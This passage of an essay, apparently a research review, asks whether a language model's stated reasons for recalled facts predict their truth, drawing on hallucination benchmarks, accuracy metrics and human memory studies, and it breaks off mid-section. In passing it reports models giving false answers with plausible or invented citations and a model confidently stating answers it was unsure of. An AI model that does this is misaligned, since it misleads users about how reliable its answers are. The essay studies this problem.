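# Whether a language model's stated reasons for a recalled fact predict that the fact is true

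## The question and how a signal of accuracy is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and can then answer factual questions without a search engine or a document to consult. Answers given this way are called closed-book answers. Many are right, but others are hallucinations, false or invented statements presented as fact, and these often read just like the right ones. A model can also support its answer by naming where it learned the fact, citing a publication, or giving a reason for its confidence. Any such support is a "stated reason". The question is whether stated reasons accompany true answers more often than false ones, and whether a reader learns anything from them that a confidence score would not provide.

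A language model asked who discovered the element hafnium might correctly answer from memory that Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy did, in Copenhagen in 1923. It could add that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* credits the two men, or give a formal citation, such as Coster and Hevesy, "On the Missing Element of Atomic Number 72", *Nature*, volume 111, page 79. An internal citation is a source like these that the model names from memory, without searching. The model could also explain that Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that element 72 would resemble zirconium and not the rare earths, so Coster and Hevesy looked in zirconium ores and found the new element's lines in the X-ray spectrum. Or it could report how it knows, perhaps saying that it remembers the discovery from histories of Bohr's institute, or that it has no particular source in mind but finds the fact very familiar. Psychologists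 study similar reports in people as source monitoring (judging where a memory came from) and remember/know judgments (whether one recollects the occasion of learning something or only finds it familiar).

### Four questions about one reason

A reader of the hafnium answer mainly wants to know whether it is true. People who argue about trusting a model's reasons often conflate this question with three related ones.

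One question is whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, which is separate from whether the claim is true. In 1911 the French chemist Georges Urbain mistakenly announced that he had found element 72, which he named celtium. A model that credited Urbain with the discovery could cite his announcement, a real publication that supports the false answer. A model could also correctly credit Coster and Hevesy but cite a journal article that does not exist. A reader who checked only the references would therefore accept Urbain as the discoverer and reject the correct answer.

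An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, but faithfulness does not settle whether the explanation is informative about the answer's truth. The story about Bohr and the zirconium ores is an accurate account of how two scientists found hafnium. The model may still have produced their names simply because they appear near the word "hafnium" in many texts, and composed the rest afterwards. Such an explanation would be unfaithful but might still be a good sign, because a model that can reproduce the Bohr story has probably learned from a fair amount of text about hafnium and could therefore be more likely to have the names right. A model could also have picked up Urbain's claim from an old textbook, accurately report that as its reason, and be wrong.

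A reason is persuasive if it makes readers trust the answer more. A volume and page number, for example, make an answer look checked even when nobody has checked it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own knowledge, points to a gap between what models know and what users believe the models know. A reason that is persuasive but not informative widens this gap because it raises trust in true and false answers alike.

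A cue's diagnostic value is how well it separates true answers from false ones. A stated reason can have diagnostic value even if it fails any of the other criteria.

### What a model keeps of its reading, and how often it is wrong

The way a language model is trained gives a reason to doubt its account of where it learned something. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that prediction slightly better. The model doesn't keep the text itself. A page about hafnium only slightly changes numbers that millions of other pages also change, and ordinary training doesn't record which page changed which number. A model can still learn to associate a fact with a source if the texts mention them together, but the source is then another learned fact, which the model can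 get wrong like any other.

Tracing a fact back to a model's training text is laborious for outsiders. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tried it with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text, about 97 million web documents, is public. For each question, they retrieved 100 candidate documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. Of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 66% had an answer in the training text. The procedure finds documents from which nanochat could have learned a fact, but it can't establish which of them it did learn from. Gu and colleagues call it an open question how and where models acquire what they know. Outsiders can't run this search for most models, because the developers don't release the training text.

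How much a good cue helps a reader depends on how often the answers are false. Recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Its questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

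For that second measure, Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% therefore means that when the model did not answer correctly, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer, not that 4% of all its answers were false.

The useful number for studying stated reasons is the share of a model's committed answers that are false, since the model gives reasons only for answers it commits to. The published scores allow an estimate. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, with zero meaning as many right as wrong. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1's net score of 46 and accuracy of 68% imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly a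 quarter of those it committed to answering. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and under 5% wrong, so about 7% of its committed answers were false. Both estimates leave out partial answers. The test also consists of hard questions, and everyday ones would presumably produce fewer errors.

Results were much worse a year earlier, in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. The scores from the two years are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) has dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores. The ranking has also changed. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November,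 Claude Fable 5.2 leads on closed-book accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra is second.

How often a model declines to answer can affect how well its stated reasons appear to predict accuracy. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI gives each model 1,000 factual questions, and a second model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that called the exercise a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Refusal rates also differ between versions of a model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A model that declines whenever it is unsure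 has already withheld many of the false answers that a missing or vague reason might have exposed, so the kind of reason that looks informative in a model that guesses could look nearly useless in one that abstains.

### Measuring a single cue

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 closed-book answers, of which 700 are true and 300 false. It names a specific source for 500 of them, and 410 of those (82%) are true. Of the 500 answers without a source, 290 (58%) are true.

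The likelihood ratio is how often a cue accompanies true answers, divided by how often it accompanies false ones. The model named a source for 58.6% of its true answers (410 of 700) and 30% of its false ones (90 of 300), so the ratio for naming a source is about 1.95. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue carries no information about whether an answer is true.

A reader applies the likelihood ratio by multiplying it by the odds that an answer is true. Before the reader looks for a source, those odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33 to 1. Finding a source multiplies them by 1.95, which gives about 4.56 to 1, the same 82% as before. A missing source has a likelihood ratio of 41.4% divided by 70%, or about 0.59, which lowers the odds to 1.38 to 1, or 58%.

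The ratio is more useful than a bare percentage when error rates differ. Suppose another model has exactly the same habits with sources, but only 7% of its answers are false, as in the estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon. About 96% of its sourced answers would be true, but the ratio would still be 1.95. The percentage would be higher only because the model makes fewer errors overall.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher on the cue than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the cue gives no information, and 1 means it separates true from false answers perfectly. The example contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a true and a false answer. Only the true answer has a source in 86,100 of them, only the false one does in 26,100, and the other 97,800 are ties. Adding half the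 ties to the 86,100 gives 135,000, and dividing by 210,000 gives an AUROC of about 0.64. AUROC is most useful for graded cues, such as a confidence score from 0 to 100, where a likelihood ratio would first require picking a cut-off.

Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true answers that a method accepts and the share of false answers that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. For a yes-or-no cue, balanced accuracy equals AUROC, so the source in the example scores 64%. Plain accuracy is a poorer guide, because a method that calls all 1,000 answers true scores 70% without distinguishing true answers from false ones.

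Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates of being right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are true. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect responses. A model can have either without the other. One that gave 70% to each of the 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUROC of 0.5, while one that gave 99% to every true answer and 98% to every false one would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated. Citations and explanations don't state a probability, so calibration does not apply to them directly. Readers have to supply the probability themselves, which in the example should be 82% for an answer with a source and 58% for one without.

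### The rival cues

A model's stated reasons are one of several kinds of evidence about whether a recalled fact is true. A user can also ask the model for its confidence as a number. Someone with technical access can read token probabilities, which the model computes for each word or fragment of a word as it writes. Measuring agreement across repeated samples takes more computing, because it involves asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the answer recurs. The popularity of a fact, meaning roughly how often it appears in text, can be assessed without access to the model, though outsiders usually have to estimate it.

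These cues vary a lot in quality. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, write long answers across 38 subject areas. They split the answers into single claims and labelled each one with the help of Google Search. Token probability did no better than chance at picking out the true claims. Asking the model for a probability reached a balanced accuracy of 53.4%, barely better than chance. Comparing each claim with 20 further responses reached 69.1%. Asking the model to judge the claim "True" or "False", and using the probability it assigned to "True" as the score, reached 69.9%. The test set had only about 270 claims, so the difference between 69.1% and 69.9% is not meaningful, but both methods did substantially better than asking for a probability.

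Token probability works on the verdict but not on the claim itself. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because one fact can be phrased in many ways, so the probability of a long sentence mostly reflects confidence in the wording. The problem is smaller in answers of a few tokens, where earlier work had found token probability useful. The hafnium question is closer to that case because its answer is two names.

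Stated confidence also predicted correctness poorly in *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which tested six small open models on trivia and multiple-choice questions. In most cases, a model's confidence score from 0 to 100 did little better than always betting on the more common outcome. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer) reached about 75% accuracy, so the activations contained information about correctness that the scores did not reflect. These models are older and much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and developers have since worked on training models to state their confidence honestly. Even so, in July 2026 Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure about.

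A fact's popularity is a strong cue to whether a model will recall it correctly, at least in the small models for which researchers can count the relevant training documents. Gu and colleagues grouped questions by the number of training documents that contained a verified answer. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high in the most frequent group, with more than fifty documents, as in the rarest, with one to five. This pattern held for models of about two billion parameters but not for the smallest ones, which could answer almost nothing from memory.

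### Added value

Popularity is also the reason for caution about the invented example, since a cue can appear to predict accuracy only because it tends to occur with another cue that does. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers concern popular facts and half concern obscure ones. The model is right about 450 of the 500 popular facts and 250 of the 500 obscure ones. It names a source for 80% of its popular answers and 20% of its obscure ones, and within each group it does so equally often for true and false answers.

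| Group of answers | Number | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, with a source | 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Popular, without a source | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Obscure, with a source | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Obscure, without a source | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| All with a source | 500 | 410 | 90 | 82% |
| All without a source | 500 | 290 | 210 | 58% |

The bottom two rows repeat the earlier figures. Whether or not an answer has a source, it is true 90% of the time for popular facts and half the time for obscure ones. Within each group, having a source therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The entire difference between 82% and 58% arises because 400 of the 500 sourced answers are about popular facts. Popularity alone has an AUROC of about 0.74, and a reader who knows how popular a fact is gains nothing by also checking for a source.

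Added value is what a cue contributes when a reader already knows the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers across samples and the popularity of the fact. It is zero in the example, but it would be positive if the model had named a source for 30% of its true obscure answers and 10% of its false ones. The model would still have named a source for 100 obscure answers, but 75 of them would be true. Of the 400 obscure answers without a source, 175 would be true, or about 44%. The likelihood ratio among obscure facts would be 3, so the cue would add value on the questions where the model is least reliable. Yet the pooled share of sourced answers that are true would rise only from 82% to 87%. A study that reports only the pooled figure therefore can't show whether a cue is useful or redundant. To find out, researchers have to compare answers that are alike on the rival cues, or build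 a predictor from those cues and check whether adding the reason improves it.

A cue with no added value can still help somebody who has no other cue. Most chatbot users see only one answer. They cannot see its token probabilities, will not ask the question twenty times, and may not know whether the fact is a popular one. In the original example, a user who believed only the sourced answers would be wrong about 18% of them, compared with 30% if they believed every answer. Somebody who could recognise popular facts could believe the same number of answers and be wrong about only 10%, but many users lack the knowledge to do this.

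A stated source helps a person tell true answers from false ones only when their questions mix popular and obscure facts. A specialist who asks only about obscure facts gets no help from it, because half of the answers are false with or without a stated source.

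## The view that stated reasons track accuracy, as they often do in human memory

The model in the invented example names sources for obscure facts as often when it is wrong as when it is right. By contrast, a person who correctly remembers an event can often say where they were or what they were thinking at the time, while someone who is mistaken tends to give fewer such details. Psychologists have measured this difference for more than a century, and their results are the best reason to expect that a language model's stated reasons could separate true answers from false ones, even among equally popular facts.

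### How people infer where a memory came from

A person who remembers locking the front door may only have thought about locking it. In their 1981 paper "Reality Monitoring", Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used that term for the task of telling memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. They assumed that a memory has no label marking it as perceived or imagined, so people have to infer its origin from what the memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain more perceptual detail, such as colours and sounds, and more context, such as time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of forming an image. A person who remembers a stiff key and a neighbour walking past probably did lock the door, but one who mostly remembers thinking "I mustn't forget the door" may not have.

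In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended this idea into the source monitoring framework, which covers any question about a memory's origin, such as whether a claim came from a newspaper or a friend. Most of these judgments are quick and rest on the general character of the memory. People can also reason more slowly from other things they know, for example that a colleague can't have told them a story because they hadn't met yet. Either kind of judgment can be wrong. Detail normally marks a memory as real, but a vividly imagined event may also have it, and a real event that received little attention may lack it.

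Under this framework, a language model's reports about its sources need not be worthless just because the model keeps no record of where it learned a fact. Human memory keeps no such record either, yet people get sources right much of the time because real and imagined events leave different kinds of memory behind. A model's reasons could be informative in the same way if learning a fact leaves something behind that inventing one does not, and if the difference shows in what the model writes. In a model trained on text, that difference can hardly be a sensory memory, such as the feel of a key, and is more likely to be knowledge of related facts.

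### Remembering and knowing

Most research on these reports uses recognition experiments. Participants study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and call each "old" or "new". Calling a studied word old is a hit, and calling a new word old is a false alarm. As early as 1913, Edward Strong asked participants about the experiences behind such decisions. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran (2014) recount in *The Two Recollections* that his participants often reported that a word had brought back the image, emotion or association it prompted when they first read it. Most of these reports accompanied hits.

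In 1985, Endel Tulving reduced such reports to a choice between two answers. When participants judge that a word was on the studied list, they say whether they "remember" it, meaning that they consciously recollect its appearance there, or just "know" that it was there. According to Brainerd and colleagues, Tulving meant recollecting the word itself. Later researchers broadened the instructions to include any detail of the occasion, such as the colour of the print or a passing thought.

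In 1996 Wayne Donaldson analysed 80 sets of remember/know data. Brainerd and colleagues report that participants said "remember" after 65% of their hits and 25% of their false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 65/25, or 2.6, compared with 1.95 for naming a source in the invented example. The AUROC for "remember" responses is 0.70.

They also report that 93% of all "remember" judgments followed hits and 7% followed false alarms. These percentages depend heavily on how often participants were right to begin with. Odds of 93 to 7 are about 13.3 to 1, and dividing them by the likelihood ratio of 2.6 gives 5.1 to 1, so about 84% of all the "old" responses were hits. A "remember" judgment therefore raises the probability that an "old" response is a hit from 84% to 93%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 70%. If one kind of reason given by a language model had the same likelihood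 ratio, and 70% of the model's answers were true, about 86% of the answers with that kind of reason would be true.

Donaldson's figures don't show whether "remember" adds anything to a confidence rating. Psychologists disagree about this because they disagree about what the judgment measures. On one account, test words evoke memories that differ only in strength, and people say "old" when the strength passes one threshold and "remember" when it passes a higher one. Donaldson compiled the data to argue for this account. If it is right, "remember" just expresses high confidence, and someone who already had a precise confidence rating would learn nothing from it.

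The rival account distinguishes the process of recollection, which brings back details, from that of familiarity, which does not. In George Mandler's well-known 1980 example, someone sees a man on a bus and is certain of having seen him before, but cannot place him until realising that he is the butcher. Certainty without any recollection is hard to explain if recollection and familiarity differ only in strength. Many two-process theorists treat recollection as all-or-nothing and familiarity as a matter of degree.

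John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a compromise in 2010. In their model, both processes vary in degree. People add them together to decide whether a word is old, but use them separately to choose between "remember" and "know". Wixted and Mickes found that participants had better memory for the source of words they "remembered" than of words they "knew", even among words they recognised with similar confidence and accuracy. Williams (2011), in a doctoral thesis, also found that reports of subjective experience were more sensitive to source accuracy than confidence ratings were. So a report of how one knows can carry information that a confidence rating leaves out, but in both studies that information concerned where the item had come from, not whether it was old.

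The label people choose also depends on the other labels offered. Williams and Lindsay (2019), in *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)*, gave all participants the same definition of "remember" but varied the other options. Participants tended to choose "remember" more often when the alternative was a feeling of familiarity than when it was "just knowing". A likelihood ratio of 2.6 therefore partly reflects the options on the questionnaire, and a model choosing from a fixed menu of labels might well be affected in the same way.

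### Justifications in people's own words

A language model usually gives its reasons in prose, so studies in which people explain their memory decisions in their own words are a closer parallel. Selmeczy and Dobbins (2014), in *Relating the content and confidence of recognition judgments*, asked participants to justify ordinary "old" and "new" decisions in writing and to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Participants distinguished remembering from knowing even though no one had explained the difference to them. They wrote "I remember" much more often when they recognized an item with high confidence, particularly alongside words such as "when", "saw" or "distinctly". Some also justified confidently calling a distinctive item new by saying they "would have remembered" it.

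These results connect people's words with their confidence, which may be misplaced. Dobbins and Kantner (2019), in *The language of accurate recognition memory*, connected the words with accuracy. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to tell from a written justification whether the decision was correct. It distinguished hits from false alarms considerably better than response speed did. It also worked on justifications from two other experiments with different procedures, so it had not just learned one group's writing habits.

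For "new" decisions, the classifier could not distinguish words that participants had correctly rejected from studied words that they had forgotten. This may be because little comes to mind in either case, so participants have nothing to report in their justifications. If the same holds for language models, reasons would be more informative when a model names a discoverer than when it denies that a person or publication exists.

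Zhang and Dobbins (2024), in *Recollective Features in the Natural Language Used to Justify Memory Decisions*, compared two classifiers of written justifications. A "bag of words" classifier uses only which words occur. The other classifier, which was more accurate, used BERT, an early language model from Google, to represent each passage in context. Its scores were also better than numerical confidence at predicting which of the tested words participants would later be able to recall. Zhang and Dobbins take this to suggest that written justifications are more sensitive to recollection than confidence ratings are.

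Recollection may not fully explain the classifiers' success. Grabman (2022) tested that explanation in a study appended to the dissertation *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements* and obtained results that were difficult to reconcile with it. Grabman calls the conclusion preliminary because the analysis departed from the preregistered plan. The cause matters less than the correlation to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is true, but it matters a great deal when applying the result to language models. They have no past occasions to relive, so a correlation that depends on reliving one has no obvious counterpart in them.

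### Eyewitnesses

Eyewitness research tests more directly what stated reasons add to a confidence rating, because witnesses in these experiments often rate their confidence numerically as well as describing it. Typically, participants watch a video of a staged crime, try to pick out the culprit from a lineup of photographs, and say how sure they are. In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* (2022), Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson used machine learning to predict from witnesses' words whether they had chosen correctly. The words contained diagnostic information that neither numerical confidence nor response time provided. Because witnesses had also explained their confidence, the classifier could use the facial features they remembered as well as phrases such as "fairly certain".

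*A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether witnesses' words helped only because the numerical scale was too crude. A witness who must choose between low, medium and high cannot record being a little less than highly confident, but can easily say so. The study compared scales with 3, 6, 21 and 101 points. The finer scales were more diagnostic than the coarser ones, but the verbal statements still contained information about accuracy that the numbers did not. The researchers recommend collecting both.

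Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024), in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, obtained a weaker result with a different design. They trained a language model to estimate from a witness's statement whether the witness's own numerical confidence was low, medium or high. They then tested it on four further data sets totalling 4,541 witnesses, all of whom had picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit. The model identified the right level 71% of the time, and its estimates predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numbers did. In the two largest data sets (1,678 and 2,499 witnesses), adding the witnesses' numbers to the model's estimates still improved the prediction of accuracy.

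Greenspan and colleagues also measured how vague each statement was. "I believe I saw this one," for example, leaves more doubt about how confident the witness is than "I'm 100% certain" does. In the two larger data sets, witnesses who made vaguer statements were less accurate, even compared with others at the same broad level of confidence. The researchers then repeated the analysis using every step of the witnesses' numerical confidence scale. In the first data set, vagueness still barely predicted accuracy (p = 0.049) and accounted for about 0.2% of the remaining variation. In the second, it no longer predicted accuracy (p = 0.52). Vagueness had therefore seemed to add information mostly because it reflected finer differences in confidence.

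Greenspan and colleagues, however, designed their model to recover confidence, so it would not necessarily pick up anything else in the statements. The classifier from 2022 could use whatever distinguished accurate witnesses, including their justifications. *A Machine Learning Investigation of Numeric and Verbal Metamemory Judgments* (Gettleman, 2026) suggests that justifications can be more useful than expressions of certainty. In one task, participants predicted during study whether they would later recall an item. Their words improved on their numerical predictions, mainly because of the justifications. But in an eyewitness task, the value of the words depended on how justifications and expressions of certainty combined.

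Justifications can also indicate when to believe a confidence rating. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues, 2023) describes a North American experiment that sorted witnesses by the reason they gave. Confidence predicted accuracy well for witnesses who mentioned a feature such as the culprit's eyes, or who remembered seeing him, but not for those who said he looked familiar, who tended to be overconfident. A reason may therefore be useful even if it is a weak predictor of accuracy by itself, because 90% confidence deserves more trust with some reasons than with others. However, other people often misread these justifications, so they may not be able to use the information in them.

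Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, combined confidence, decision time and the language of witnesses' justifications. Each independently predicted accuracy, and the three together predicted it best. Accurate witnesses tended to compare a face directly with their memory ("that's him"), while inaccurate ones tended to compare the faces with each other ("he looks the most like him"). The language also predicted whether witnesses were right to reject everyone in a lineup, whereas in the word-recognition experiments it failed to predict accuracy for "new" decisions. Rejecting a lineup involves examining several faces, which may give a witness more to explain than dismissing a single word.

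How well stated reasons predict accuracy also depends on who gives them. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues found that the language of people who were good at recognising faces was a better guide to their accuracy than the language of people who were bad at it. *The Language of Recollection in Support of Recognition Memory Decisions*, a review of the word-recognition studies, reports that classifier scores track differences in accuracy between people. By analogy, a language model's reasons might be most informative in the models that know most, or in the subjects that a given model knows best. Reasons would then be least informative where a model knows least, which is where readers need the most help. The studies were also conducted under favourable conditions, and feedback after a lineup can make a witness's words a worse guide to accuracy.

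### From remembered events to general knowledge

Nearly all of these experiments test whether people remember an event, such as a word appearing on a list or a man stealing a wallet. For such memories, recollecting the event is direct evidence for the answer, because the question is whether the event happened. The hafnium question is different, because someone may accurately remember being taught that Urbain discovered element 72 and still be wrong about who discovered it.

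Barber, Rajaram and Marsh (2008), in *Fact learning*, came close to testing this. Their participants read stories containing both correct and misleading information, then took general knowledge tests immediately and two days later. They marked each answer as one they remembered, just knew or found familiar. Over the two days, answers from the stories shifted from "remember" to "just know". The pattern was similar for correct and misleading information, though the shift was greater for correct information. Remembering where one read a fact was therefore a much better sign of having read it than of its truth. If anything, "just knowing" may have been the better sign of truth after two days.

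Students show a similar change as they learn. In *Changes in memory awareness during learning* (1997), Conway, Gardiner and colleagues studied first-year psychology students who took multiple-choice examinations after four lecture courses and three research methods courses. The students marked each answer as remembered, known, familiar or guessed. In the lecture courses, the higher-performing students gave more "remember" answers than the others. In the methods courses they gave more "know" answers, and the same was true when students later retook one of the lecture course examinations. Conway and colleagues suggest that knowledge begins as memories of particular occasions, and that the memories of those occasions gradually fade while the knowledge remains. Herbert and Burt (2001), in *Memory awareness and schematization*, found the same shift in a research methods course but not in a lecture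 course.

The comparison is between stronger and weaker students, so it doesn't give a likelihood ratio for individual answers. But it does cast some doubt on the idea that remembering a source is the best sign of knowing a fact. Most educated people can't remember when they learned that Paris is the capital of France, because they have met the fact so often that no one occasion stands out. A language model trained on thousands of documents that state a fact is in a somewhat similar position, so its inability to name a source would be a poor reason to doubt the answer.

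Pereverseff and Bodner (2020), in *Comparing Recollection and Nonrecollection Memory States for Recall of General Knowledge*, provide the closest human parallel to a language model's closed-book answers. In two experiments, participants answered general knowledge questions from memory and said whether they remembered learning each answer, remembered something related, just knew it, found it familiar or were guessing. They reported some form of recollection for nearly half of their correct answers, which is surprisingly often because people supposedly retain general knowledge without remembering when they learned it.

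In the 2018 master's thesis *Examining Memory States for General Knowledge*, Pereverseff reports that answers participants remembered learning were about as accurate as those they just knew. Both were much more accurate than answers that merely felt familiar, and guesses were the least accurate. People's reports of how they know a general knowledge answer therefore help predict whether it is correct, mainly by separating answers they remember or just know from those that only feel familiar. However, participants were also highly confident in answers they remembered or just knew and much less confident in those that felt familiar, so a confidence rating alone might have separated most of the same answers.

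Retrieving general knowledge may still involve something like recollection. Kempnich, Urquhart and colleagues tested for this in *Evidence for the contribution of a threshold retrieval process to semantic memory* by examining how accuracy varied with confidence. They expected that retrieving the right answer would help people reject wrong ones as well as recognise right ones. For example, someone who recalls that Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes can confidently reject Eric Liddell. In an experiment with 506 participants, a statistical model that included this kind of all-or-nothing retrieval gave the best overall fit. In a second experiment with 316 participants, however, people's scores for this kind of retrieval were uncorrelated with their scores for recollecting events. The two abilities may work in similar ways, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

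### What the argument for language models requires

The argument for language models requires only that a model know more about the context of a true answer than of a false one, not that it recollect its training. A model that has learned who discovered hafnium has usually learned it from texts that also mention Copenhagen, the X-ray spectrum and the zirconium ores. When it explains its answer, it can use those facts, which fit the names it has just given. A model that has guessed a name has learned no such connection between that person and hafnium, so it might fall back on general remarks about careful chemical analysis, which would suit almost any element.

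A model's stated reasons could predict whether its answer is true even if they don't faithfully describe how it produced the answer. An answer without a source could also be reliable, since a model may give accurate information about hafnium without being able to identify the documents it learned it from.

It is harder to argue that reasons add value, because models tend to know more about popular subjects in general. Reasons would have to distinguish between equally popular facts, and they might do so in two ways. First, popularity only estimates what a model has had the chance to learn, whereas a specific and correct detail shows something the model did learn. Second, researchers have found information about correctness in small models' internal activations that the models' confidence scores leave out, and reasons could express it. Experiments on people cannot establish whether they do.

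Even in people, the amount of information that comes to mind is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) studied the feeling of being about to recall an answer. He proposed that this feeling depends on how much partial information a question brings to mind, whether or not the information is correct. He gave 36 psychology students 95 general knowledge questions and asked them to judge how likely they were to recognise each answer among four options. He deliberately included questions that tend to draw a particular wrong answer, just as many people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

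The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that more students attempted to answer, regardless of whether they could later recognise the right answer. The feeling predicted recognition for questions that drew mostly correct answers, but for questions that drew mostly wrong ones, the relationship disappeared or reversed, so that a stronger feeling went with a lower chance of being right. Koriat concludes that people have no access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve. The feeling is usually accurate only because what people retrieve is usually correct.

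If language models work in a similar way, detailed reasons should suggest that an answer is right on most questions, but wrong where the training text is misleading. A model trained only on texts from the 1910s could support a wrong answer about celtium with many true details, such as that Urbain had already isolated lutetium, that he had been examining the residues of rare earths, and that he had seen spectral lines he could not match to any known element.

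## The view that stated reasons are composed after the answer

Those details would be true even though the answer was false, because a model that had already produced Urbain as its answer could draw on what it had learned about him. On the second view, stated reasons normally arise this way, with the model producing an answer and then writing a justification that a well-read person would find plausible. If plausible justifications are as easy to write for wrong answers as for right ones, their likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

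There is good evidence from both people and models that many stated reasons do not describe how an answer came about. This evidence does not by itself show that such reasons also fail to predict whether the answer is true.

### How people explain their responses

Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it just came to them. The psychologist George Miller used this example to show how little people notice of their own memory at work, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) cited it in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. People are much more fluent in explaining why they chose something or liked somebody. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these explanations come from general theories about what usually causes such behaviour, not from observing one's own mind.

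In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

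Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's reports of what had influenced their judgments with the guesses of outsiders. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had not seen the file predicted these influences. For three of the qualities, including likeability, the participants' reports were nearly unrelated to the real effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14. For intelligence the correlation was 0.94, but the outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

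Their conclusions remain controversial. They conceded that the factors they manipulated may have mattered less than the reasons people gave, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this argument, a shopper who doesn't notice that an item's position on the right influenced her may still know how she went about choosing. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended people's reports of what they attend to during a task, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. That defence applies less to recalling a maiden name or the discoverer of hafnium, because there are few steps to notice.

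A bigger limitation for judging recalled facts is that the choice of a detergent or a pair of stockings has no right answer. "Tide is the best-known detergent" was a poor account of why the word came to mind, but it may well have been true. The intelligence ratings also show that people can be right about themselves by applying a general theory. So the experiments are good evidence that reasons can be unfaithful, but they don't test whether such reasons accompany true answers more often than false ones.

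### Convincing memories of things that did not happen

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott tested this in 1995 for memories of words. Their participants heard lists of words related to a missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" for "sleep". On a later recognition test, for lists they had already tried to recall, participants said they had heard 79% of the studied words and 81% of the missing ones. They said they "remembered" hearing 57% of the studied words and 58% of the missing ones.

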